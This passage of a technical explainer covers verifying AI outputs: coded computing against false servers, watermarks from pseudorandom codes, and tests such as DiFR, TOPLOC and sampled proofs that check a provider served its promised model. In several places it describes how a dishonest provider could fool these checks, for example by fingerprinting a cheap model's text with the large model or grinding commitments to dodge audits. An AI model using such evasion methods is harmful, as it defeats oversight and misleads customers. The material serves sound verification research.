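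Tolerating E wrong servers when answering K queries takes 2K + 2E servers, while plain replication takes (2E + 1)K. For eight queries and two wrong servers, that is 20 instead of 40. Using fewer servers reduces accuracy, because the curve only approximates the model's answers, while replication returns them exactly. Even with no wrong servers, when Soleymani and colleagues grouped eight queries and one server failed to reply, accuracy on small photographs was 12–16% below the original model's for five network architectures. Parity models were much less accurate with groups this large, and they don't protect against servers that return false answers.

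### Limits on lying servers

Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *General Coded Computing*, also place the answers on a curve, but they limit the damage from wrong answers without looking for them. Their decoder chooses the curve u that minimises

(1/N) Σ |u(βⱼ) − yⱼ|² + λ ∫ |u″|².

The first term measures how far the curve is from the N servers' answers, and the second penalises bending. With a small λ, the curve passes close to every answer, including the false ones. A large λ makes the curve too stiff to follow sudden jumps, but also less accurate when all the servers are honest.

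In *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (2026), the same authors extend the proof to functions with many inputs and outputs. They assume an adversary who knows the queries and the code, controls up to q servers and can return any values within a fixed range. Apart from a term that soon becomes negligible, the worst-case squared error is at most of the order of

λ^(3/4) + (q/N)² λ^(−1/2).

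The first part of the bound is the error from stiffness, and the second is the error from false results. Choosing λ proportional to (q/N)^(8/5) balances the two, making each of order (q/N)^(6/5). The bound therefore falls by a factor of about 16 when the share of servers returning false results drops from one in ten to one in a hundred.

Adding servers no longer helps if the adversary controls a fixed share of them. Each recovered answer is a weighted sum of what the servers return, and the weights add up to one. The q servers with the largest weights, out of N, have a combined weight of at least q/N. If the adversary controls those servers and they all return the most extreme allowed value, in whichever direction does more damage, the error is at least q/N times the largest allowed value. An adversary with 10% of the servers can therefore always shift an answer by at least a tenth of that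 value. This proof covers only the smoothing decoder, but the 2025 paper shows that, for some functions, no smooth encoder and decoder can bring the error to zero when the adversary controls a fixed share of the servers.

The 2025 experiments covered the function x sin x and LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the error fell as the number of servers grew. A drawback for monitoring is that the method never indicates that anything was wrong. But its decoding time grows only in proportion to the number of servers, whereas Moradi and colleagues estimate that the search time in *ApproxIFER* grows with the cube of that number.

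### Hiding the query from the servers

So far each server has received a mixture of queries, which may still reveal a good deal about them. Adding random numbers to the mixture can hide the queries completely, as a small example shows. Let all arithmetic be modulo 11, so that numbers wrap round after 10. The user's query is X = 3. The user draws a random number R, say 5, and sends server z the share X + zR:

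| Server | Share received | Answer (double the share) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |

Every possible share is equally likely whatever X is, so a single server's share reveals nothing about X. The answers lie on the line 2X + 2Rz, and any two of them determine its value at z = 0, which is 2X = 6. The third provides a check, because the first answer minus twice the second plus the third must be zero, and here 5 − 8 + 3 = 0. If server 2 returned 5 instead of 4, the result would be −2, or 9 modulo 11.

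This example nearly reproduces the quantum design. The check gives zero for every query and every mask, and the servers compute without seeing the query. The user, who already holds the query, can run the check, or could send the three answers to an auditor who is allowed to know the final answer. However, two servers that compare their shares can solve for both R and X. Protection against t colluding servers requires t random masks.

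These masks use up redundancy. Borah, Harshan and Sharma (2026), in *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers*, give the number of correct answers needed to recover the results for k queries when f is a polynomial of degree D: (k + t − 1)D + 1. Every two further answers allow the correction of one wrong one. For 21 servers, three queries and a quadratic function, their formula gives:

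| Colluding servers the masks protect against | Correct answers needed | Wrong answers it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | 17 | 2 |

The degree D is the main obstacle for neural networks. Ten layers that each squared their input would make a polynomial of degree 1,024. Serving three queries with protection against three colluders would then take 5,121 servers, before any allowance for errors.

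*Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing applied to general distributed learning* (Martínez-Luaña, Fernández-Veiga and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by using the same kind of approximate curve as *ApproxIFER*. The method works for functions that are not polynomials, but it uses ordinary real numbers, and no random real number is equally likely to take every value. The privacy is therefore imperfect, because a share far above zero is still slightly more likely to come from a large query than from a small one.

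The leakage limit comes from treating the query as a radio signal, the masks as noise and the colluding servers as antennas, then applying the standard formula for how much information such a channel can carry. In the simplest case, with one query and one equally weighted mask ten times its size, the limit is log₂(1.01), or about 0.014 bits. Larger masks reduce leakage but make the recovered answer less precise.

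Rounding also creates a conflict over where to place untrusted servers on the curve. Borah and colleagues simulated 21 servers, of which the operator distrusted 12. Three of these might pool the data they received, and three might return false results. The best arrangement for privacy put 11 of the 12 distrusted servers side by side at one end of the curve. The masks are at that end, and a share taken exactly at a mask's position contains only the mask. The best arrangement for detecting false results spread the distrusted servers out, because rounding makes it easy to confuse a server that returns false results with an honest neighbour. Each arrangement did markedly worse on the other goal, and a compromise reduced both problems.

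With exact arithmetic, placement would not affect how well the code finds the sources of false results. The simulation also assumed generous precision. Its masks were roughly ten trillion times as large as the data. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, so adding such a mask leaves only about three for the data.

*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines masks with an error check in a working system. A data owner sends masked shares of its training images to several workers and decodes their results in overlapping groups. A group fails if its decoded result is too far from a reference value. The pattern of failed groups points to the faulty workers, much as the three parities in Hamming's code point to a faulty digit. The owner sets the tolerance by first running a small sample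 of the computation locally and measuring how much honest results differ.

The test used a small network learning to read handwritten digits. When some workers added noise to their results, accuracy after five rounds was 63% without protection and 98% with it. Without an attack, the protected system reached 97% and the unprotected one 98%. The masks do not add to this resistance. In a related test, where participants trained on their own data and pooled their updates, the masked system under attack reached only 59% when it averaged the updates and 98% when it took their median.

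The privacy result is less reassuring because the system leaked about as much as the theory allowed: an estimated 1.01 bits per data element, against a predicted limit of one bit. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues take the match as support for their theory. However, one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about each element.

None of these papers tests a large language model, though Martínez-Luaña and colleagues say they are extending their work to generative AI. Text is harder than images. The sum of two photographs is still a grid of pixels, but words must be converted into lists of numbers before they can be added. Also, an image classifier makes only one choice, at the end, while a language model chooses one word at a time and feeds each choice back in. A small approximation error can therefore change a word and everything after it.

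### Steering the random choices in text

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random. The provider can watermark the text by choosing random numbers for these draws that follow a hidden pattern, then looking for the pattern in the text later. This creates a code space for ordinary prose, with the redundancy added during writing, as the stabilizer design requires.

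Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes*, explain the steering step, which they take from Christ and Gunn's work on pseudorandom codes. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The provider gives every token its own string of about 17 bits, so choosing a token becomes a series of choices between 0 and 1. The model gives the next bit a probability q of being 1. An ordinary program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if the number is at most q. The watermarking program takes a bit Y from a codeword and draws the number from the lower half of the range if Y is 1 and from the upper half if Y is 0.

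If q is 0.8 and Y is 1, the number is at most 0.5 and the program always writes a 1. If Y is 0, the number falls between 0.5 and 1, and the program writes a 1 with probability 0.6. When Y is itself as random as a coin toss, the overall chance of a 1 is half of 1 plus half of 0.6, which is still 0.8. The watermark therefore doesn't change how often the model would choose each bit, but the written bit now matches Y 70% of the time. In general, the chance of a match is 1 − |½ − q|:

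| Model's probability of a 1 | Chance that the written bit matches the codeword |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

In the last row the model can output only one value, so the bit does not depend on the codeword. This kind of watermark is weak in predictable text, such as a well-known quotation or the answer to a sum. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies this problem.

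### Counting hidden parity checks

The codeword has to look random to everyone except the provider. Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, do this with a secret list of parity checks, each covering only a few positions. The provider draws a random string that passes all the checks, flips some of its bits at random and steers the text towards the result. The flips are needed because an outsider who collected enough unflipped codewords could find the checks by linear algebra. Finding them despite the flips requires solving a problem called learning parity with noise, in which a hidden rule must be recovered from many parity equations, some of them wrong. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible at large sizes, and *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that the security of known pseudorandom codes rests on a strong form of that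 belief.

To test a text, the provider converts it back into bits and counts how many of the secret checks hold. Suppose each check covers three bits, and steering errors and later edits have together flipped 10% of the bits. A check still holds if none of its bits or exactly two of them flipped:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.729 + 0.027 = 0.756.

An unmarked text passes each check half the time. If the provider has 500 checks that behave independently, a marked text passes about 378 and an unmarked one about 250. The unmarked count has a standard deviation of about 11, so the gap is more than 11 standard deviations. An alarm threshold of 300 would mistake fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 for a marked one, and would almost never miss a marked text.

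The 10% figure is optimistic for most prose, since it would require the model to be almost undecided about every bit. If 30% of bits are flipped, each check holds with probability 0.532, and a marked text passes only 266 of the 500. Reliable detection would then take about 5,000 checks. Larger checks are also less likely to hold. With 10% of bits flipped, a check on ten bits holds only 55% of the time. But very small checks are easier for an outsider to find. A text of 1,000 bits has about 166 million groups of three, few enough for a computer to test them all on a large collection of marked texts. Real codes therefore need checks on more than three bits.

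*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) sets out what such a watermark should guarantee. The detector should almost never flag a given unmarked text, and nobody without the key should be able to distinguish marked text from the model's usual output. The mark should also survive a small number of edits, even if the editor knows the key. Insertions and deletions shift every later bit, so each check then compares the wrong bits. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) contributes to research on codes that tolerate such shifts.

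### What happened when researchers edited the text

Chao and colleagues deal with shifts by tying the codeword to the text. Their program derives five bits from the previous token and a secret string, expands them to 12 with an error-correcting code, and steers the next token towards the result. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the detector derives five bits from the first in the same way, decodes the second to five bits, and counts how many match. It therefore compares messages rather than counting parity checks. Deleting a token affects only the pairs around it.

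The experiment used 100 responses to each of ten prompts, generated by the language model Llama-3-8B. It measured how often the detector recognised edited versions of these texts at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The results below are for texts of 150 tokens. The third column shows the same method without error correction, and the last shows an older watermark that favours a secret list of words and so changes the model's style.

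| Edit | Chao and colleagues' code | Same method, no error correction | Pseudorandom code | Favoured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 77% | 76% | 86% |
| Replace 20% of tokens | 59% | 51% | 42% | 50% |
| Delete 20% of tokens | 68% | 60% | 0% | 64% |
| Translate to Russian and back | 49% | 45% | 1% | 36% |
| Paraphrase with the same model | 38% | 37% | 16% | 32% |

Error correction helped by at most eight percentage points, and hardly at all against paraphrasing. Most of the advantage over the pseudorandom code came from tying the codeword to the previous token. The comparison is a limited test of Christ and Gunn's idea, because Chao and colleagues tested the idea with the same 12-bit code as their own method, and a secure version would need a much longer code. Their own method recognised only 34% of unedited 30-token texts.

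Tying the codeword to the previous token weakens secrecy, because the same token always leads to the same codeword and so biases the next choice the same way every time. Each choice has the right probabilities when averaged over all possible secret strings, but a provider uses one string for many texts. Someone who collected enough of those texts could notice which tokens appear too often after a common word.

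### What the detector learns and what it misses

The detector needs the text in readable form, so the checker is not blind. It works without interpreting the text and without access to the prompt or the model. Its result is nearly blind, but the exact count reveals something about the content. A model has more choices when writing a story than when listing capital cities, so the story follows the codeword more closely and scores higher. Reporting only whether the count passes a threshold hides most of this difference for long texts, but short or predictable texts will fail more often.

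A watermark that survives editing is a poor detector of small changes. Suppose someone edits a marked text of 150 tokens to change the day of a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The text has about 2,550 bits, and the edit replaces at most 17 of them. Of 500 three-bit checks, about ten include one of those bits, so the expected number of checks that pass falls by fewer than three, which is well within the ordinary variation between marked texts. The detector would detect a rewrite of most of the message, but a digital signature on the finished text would reveal even a one-letter change.

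The steering works in the same way for true and false sentences, so a marked falsehood passes as easily as a marked truth.

The watermark can expose a reseller that promises one provider's model and secretly returns text from another, because the substitute's text lacks the mark. But a provider that holds the key can make its own substitution undetected by steering a small, cheap model towards the same codewords as its best one, so that the detector accepts text from both. Telling the two models apart requires evidence from the computation itself, such as fingerprints of the model's internal values.

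## Tests of whether the promised model produced the output

A company that sells access to a large language model can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, or by storing the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. It can also degrade its answers by accident, for example through a bug in the code that picks each word. The customer gets fluent text in all these cases, so a test needs evidence about the computation that produced the text.

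### Why running the model again is not enough

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could send it the same prompt and compare the two answers, but identical copies often disagree. Rounded sums depend on the order of addition, which varies with the chip, the software and how many other requests the processor is handling. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its top-ranked token, and produced 80 different answers.

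Karvonen and colleagues therefore have the verifier feed the trusted copy the prompt and the provider's finished answer in a single pass, rather than letting the copy write its own answer. This shows what the trusted copy would have chosen at each position, given the provider's words up to that point, so a disagreement at the tenth word doesn't affect the comparison at the eleventh. Replaying a text this way is also often three to five times as fast as writing it, because the processor can handle all the words in parallel.

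### Scoring each token against a shared seed

Models usually choose tokens at random, so a dishonest provider can attribute an unlikely token to chance. A token with a 5% probability, for example, should be chosen one time in twenty. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, removes this excuse by making the provider and the verifier use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers.

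The method suits a common way of choosing tokens. For each candidate token i, the model computes a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The program adds random noise gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how varied the text is, and picks the token with the largest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

A verifier with the seed can regenerate the noise and work out which token should have won. The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the winning total and the total of the token that the provider actually returned. Here is an example with a temperature of 1:

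| Candidate | Verifier's logit | Shared noise | Total | Score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Thursday | 2.90 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 0.05 |
| Friday | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.30 |

Rounding could plausibly change Tuesday to Thursday but is unlikely to change it to Friday. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

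Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. The honest set-ups used different processors and software. The faulty ones used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, the wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was the hardest to check. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a random faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

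| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The test needs hundreds of tokens because a degraded model usually picks the same token as the original. With 4-bit weights, 92–93% of tokens still matched the verifier's. Karvonen and colleagues report an honest match rate of over 98%. This holds for the two smaller models, but the rate for the largest ranged from 95% to almost 100% depending on the set-up. The AUC also overstates how well the test would work in practice, because it includes performance at high false-alarm rates. When the researchers allowed false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches, the 300-token figure for 4-bit weights fell from 0.999 to 0.977.

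The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs used different hardware, and the resulting rounding differences produced scores as large as the fault did. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The results also depend on which runs count as honest. One set-up ran the largest model correctly but in a different software library. Its mean score was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. However, these means leave out tokens that the verifier's settings ruled out completely, which were more common with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this set-up from their main results because its behaviour differed too much to be treated as noise. Excluding it is reasonable if the provider has promised particular software, but if the provider has promised only a particular model, the test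 could wrongly flag an honest run.

A verifier without the seed can instead measure how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy, but this test is easier to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original's, the test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still caught the substitution.

### Fingerprints of the hidden states

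A token reveals nothing about a degraded model when both models choose the same one. Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' other method, avoids this by comparing the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers from which they compute their logits. A hidden state a often has 4,096 numbers or more, which is too many to send for every token. The provider and verifier therefore generate the same random matrix P with only a few rows, and the provider sends the short list

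f = Pa.

The verifier computes a list the same way from its own replay and measures the distance between the two lists. These random projections roughly preserve distances, so hidden states that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. As with Freivalds' random vector, a few random combinations can replace a much longer comparison.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, and the 8-bit cache from about 16. But its fingerprint does not test how the provider chose its tokens. When the provider used the wrong seed, Activation-DiFR did about as well as guessing, with a 1% limit on false alarms.

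*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, keeps the 128 largest values of the final hidden state once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. It stores these values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262,000 needed for the full hidden states of those tokens. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponents.

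In Ong and colleagues' tests, no combination of hardware and software produced more than 28 such differences when the provider was honest, while using a different model produced at least 125. Even adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. But the margin was small when the provider used 8-bit arithmetic. In Karvonen and colleagues' hardest comparison, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache across different processors with an AUC of 0.999, and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

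### Consistent output and authentic output

A provider could write an answer with a small, cheap model, then run the finished text once through the large model it promised and fingerprint the resulting hidden states. A verifier that runs the same text through the large model would get the same fingerprint, apart from rounding, so the answer would pass even though the large model generated none of it.

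A fingerprint therefore shows that a text is consistent with a set of hidden states, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues call this the difference between reconstructability and generation authenticity, and Ong and colleagues list this gap among the limitations of their method.

A provider can still save money by cheating this way, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that it gains nothing because it still has to run the correct model. By their own estimate, replaying a text is several times cheaper than writing it. If the replay costs a quarter as much as writing with the large model, and writing with the small model costs a tenth as much, the provider spends 35% of what it would spend if it were honest.

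Token-DiFR makes this much harder, because at almost every position the small model's token would have to be the one the large model would choose with the same seed. Providers also use small models legitimately in speculative decoding, where the small model proposes tokens and the large model checks each one and replaces those it rejects. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested Token-DiFR on such systems, but expect the provider would have to record how it chose each token.

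### Who still sees the conversation

The average Token-DiFR score resembles a syndrome because it is a single number that stays close to zero in an honest run, whatever the conversation is about. Like the watermark count, it is not perfectly content-blind, because near-ties between tokens should be more common in some texts than in others, but reducing it to a pass or fail makes it nearly so.

The verifier, however, is not content-blind, because replaying the answer requires the full prompt and answer in readable form, the weights and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. Fingerprint methods need the same texts. Even a fingerprint sent without its text is sensitive, because anyone with the weights and the projection can check a guess at the text by computing its fingerprint and comparing the two.

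A provider can run these tests on its own traffic without showing the conversations to anyone new, but outsiders then have to trust its report. If the provider keeps its weights secret, outsiders cannot run the tests themselves.

Auditors can avoid reading private conversations by sending their own prompts. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 test prompts to five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always takes its top-ranked token and the seed doesn't matter. Two services had scores close to those for the number formats they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could defeat these checks by using the promised model for all temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

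### Test tokens inside an encrypted prompt

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, come closer to the quantum design by putting the test inside the private request. Their method assumes that the provider runs the model on an encrypted prompt, using one of several existing techniques, and that the model's weights are public. It works as follows:

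1. The user picks a short sequence of test tokens, usually three, from a large public list for which a trusted party has already computed the correct logits.
2. The user inserts them at random positions in the prompt and sets the model's attention so that the test tokens and the real ones cannot influence each other.
3. The user encrypts everything, and the provider runs the model and returns encrypted logits for every position.
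4. The user decrypts the logits and compares those of the test tokens with the list.

The test result doesn't depend on the prompt, because the prompt cannot affect the test tokens. The provider, which runs the computation, can't read the conversation or tell which tokens are the test, but the user who checks the result already has the conversation.

The test also distinguishes models well. Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the test logits by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471.

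The three test tokens check only a sample of the computation, though. With some kinds of encryption, the provider can still tell the positions apart and could process only some of them. If it processes a random half of a 100-token prompt with three test tokens, it passes about 12% of the time. If it skips a single random token, it passes 97% of the time. The test also misses a hardware fault that affects only a real token. The method is much better at catching a wrong model than an isolated error.

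The test adds almost no overhead, but the encrypted computation it relies on is slow. Pal and colleagues report that a variant of their method is about 15 times as fast as a leading zero-knowledge system on one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. They describe zero-knowledge systems as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, so the variant is still far too slow for most uses.

### Proving a sample of the computation

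Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a computation without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. To reduce the work of proving, *Seal, Then Sample* has the provider prove only part of each computation. The provider runs the model, divides the record of the computation into chunks and publishes a commitment to the numbers that pass between them. A random draw then selects the chunks the provider must prove, in addition to the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

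The largest test used Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and limited the prompt and answer to eight tokens combined. The provider's side committed to 163 chunks and proved five. The whole run took about 13.9 hours, plus 5.4 hours of preparation that each model needs only once. Verification took 46 seconds.

Five random draws from 163 chunks would catch a single bad one 3.1% of the time. But only three of the five proofs were random, so a bad chunk in the middle had a 3 in 161 chance of discovery, or 1.9%. If b of the 161 middle chunks are bad, the chance of catching at least one is

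1 − C(161 − b, 3) / C(161, 3),

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n.

| Bad chunks out of 161 | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 14.3% |
| 40 | 57.8% |
| 80 | 87.5% |
| 120 | 98.4% |

A provider that runs a cheaper model throughout would make most of the chunks wrong, so this sample would almost certainly expose it. But a provider could also alter one chunk's output values and compute everything after that correctly. Only that chunk would be wrong, even though the answer might be completely different. The record of the computation lacks the redundancy of an error-correcting code with a large distance, which would spread such a change over many symbols. Catching this single-chunk fault with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits.

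The random draw must also come from an outside source, after the provider has published its commitments. If the commitments themselves determine the draw, a cheating provider can keep making small changes until the draw misses the bad chunks. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

The proofs also cover an integer version of the model rather than the floating-point version that companies normally run. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions. A valid proof for the integer version is therefore weak evidence that a normal service computed its answer correctly. A valid proof also doesn't show that the provider did as much computation as a large model requires, because *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can choose secret weights that make much of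 the computation trivial.

The 13.9 hours are a poor guide to how long proofs take in general. Running the integer model on a single processor thread took 13.5 of those hours, and committing to the chunks and proving five of them took 21 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. The two systems with reported comparisons to ordinary inference are between about 10 and 1,000 times slower.

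### What the proofs hide

In *Seal, Then Sample*, the verifier sees the prompt and answer. The paper doesn't claim that its proofs are zero-knowledge, so they may also reveal something about the weights.

Other systems do use zero-knowledge proofs, but mainly to protect the provider. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, uses them to keep the model's parameters private. That is enough when the verifier is the customer, who already has the prompt and answer and wants to know which model produced the answer. For an outside auditor who should not see the conversation, the proof must hide the prompt and answer.

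*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) partly provides it. The auditor can receive a commitment to the prompt instead of the prompt, but still sees the answer, and the provider sees both the prompt and the answer. Wang measured complete proofs only for very small networks and estimates that proving one pass through the smallest GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes.

Secrecy does not seem to be the main reason proving takes so long. *Sable* (2026) describes a prover without zero knowledge that takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model. The same paper reports 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter for FlashProve, which includes zero knowledge, although the two ran on different models and hardware.

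In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider runs its usual floating-point software instead of the integer version of the model. It records the values passing through the model, then proves a random sample of operations. The proof checks each sampled operation using its recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one operation to the next. The proof does not reveal the weights, any hidden instructions from the provider or any hidden reasoning by the model, but the verifier has the customer's request and the visible answer.

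With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make proving about 6.6 times as much work. Even the smaller of Song's two sampling schemes, with 153 samples, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Song also describes a leak in zero-knowledge systems that prove an integer version of the model. When two tokens are nearly tied, the integer and floating-point versions may choose different ones, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it gave. Whether this happens depends on the model's hidden values, so a missing proof reveals something about them, even though the proofs themselves reveal nothing. Over enough requests, an observer could use the pattern of missing proofs to distinguish between two possible sets of hidden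 values.

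## Experiments on agreement between answers and on shared mistakes

An answer may be wrong even if the promised model produced it. An operator without an answer key can look for mistakes by asking the model a related question, or by asking another model the same question, and comparing the answers. How useful this comparison is depends on how often the answers are both wrong.

### Parity checks over meaning

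Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give language models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that judges them separately should accept exactly one. With 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", the number of ones must be odd, which makes this a parity check:

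| "Smaller" | "Larger" | Verdicts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Both right | Passes |
| 1 | 1 | One wrong | Fails |
| 0 | 0 | One wrong | Fails |
| 0 | 1 | Both wrong | Passes |

Someone who saw only the parity would know that the model's verdicts contradicted each other, but not what the claims were about. In the last row, two mistakes turn one valid pair of verdicts into the other, which is a logical error.

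*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) puts such checks in a general form. If several questions are related in a known way, their true answers must be related in a matching way, so any set of answers that breaks this relation contains at least one mistake. The method suits problems whose answers nobody can grade. In chess, for example, rotating a board without pawns or castling leaves its value unchanged. Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human, rates positions from −1 to 1. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions.

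Fluri and colleagues checked the models' forecasts against four rules. The table gives the share of each model's tests in which the violation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to one | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 31% | 13% |
| Totals such as "people who have climbed Everest" never fall over time | 42% | 16% |
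| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

When the researchers repeated questions word for word, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large violations of the rewording rule.

### Pricing a contradiction

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten rules and measured violations in money. In one of its examples, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that Donald Trump will be elected US president and 0.7 that someone else will. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A trader who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whoever wins. This certain profit of $0.20 is called arbitrage. If the probabilities summed to 0.8, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

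An auditor can detect this contradiction from the sum alone. The sum 1.2 could also come from 0.6 and 0.6, or from 0.9 and 0.3. Consistent forecasts always sum to 1, whatever the event and however likely it is, so the check is content-blind.

The auditor can check the sum without receiving the individual probabilities. Suppose two servers hold one forecast each and share a secret random number R. One sends 0.5 + R and the other sends 0.7 − R, with numbers wrapping round at a fixed limit, as in the masked queries described earlier. The auditor adds them and gets 1.2. A large violation still reveals something about the forecasts, because a sum of 1.9 requires both probabilities to be at least 0.9.

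Paleka and colleagues' own price needs both numbers. They imagine a market in which moving a price becomes more expensive as it approaches 0 or 1. If p and q are the forecasts for an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.043, more than four times the 0.01 threshold for a violation. For 0.9 and 0.3, which have the same sum, it gives 0.067. The formula gives higher values to errors near certainty. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but the formula gives 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

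Someone has to match the questions by meaning before anyone can add the numbers. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the related questions, then used another language model call to reject pairs that didn't fit. The match must be exact. Fluri and colleagues pair "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" with a question about "less than or equal to half". If the second question asked about "fewer than half", both answers could be no, because exactly 50 of the 100 senators might be women. A perfect forecaster would then fail the check.

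The auditor can therefore check the sum without seeing the content, but whoever prepares the questions has to see it. Public test questions avoid this privacy problem, though they test the model in general rather than the answer a particular user received.

### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks. Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency is related to accuracy in practice, using language models' forecasts of events whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

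The most informative rule was the one for conditional probabilities, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). Across forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the negation check, which is the easiest to run blind, was an unreliable guide to accuracy. Some of the positive correlations may arise because better models are both more accurate and more consistent.

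Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove the arbitrage under one rule, violations of that rule fell, but accuracy did not reliably improve. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model on the outcomes of past events reduced arbitrage by 15% overall but made its negation errors worse.

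Newer models do well on the simplest consistency rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested rarely gave a narrow outcome a higher probability than a broader one that included it. But *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which used stock-market forecasts, found that arbitrage was still common and often large, particularly among forecasts with many logical links. Consistency checks may therefore have to become more elaborate as models improve, which would also make matching questions harder.

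*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy from a method that examines the model's reasoning when its forecasts conflict. This sacrifices privacy, because the reasoning is likely to describe the subject in detail.

### A syndrome from a search engine

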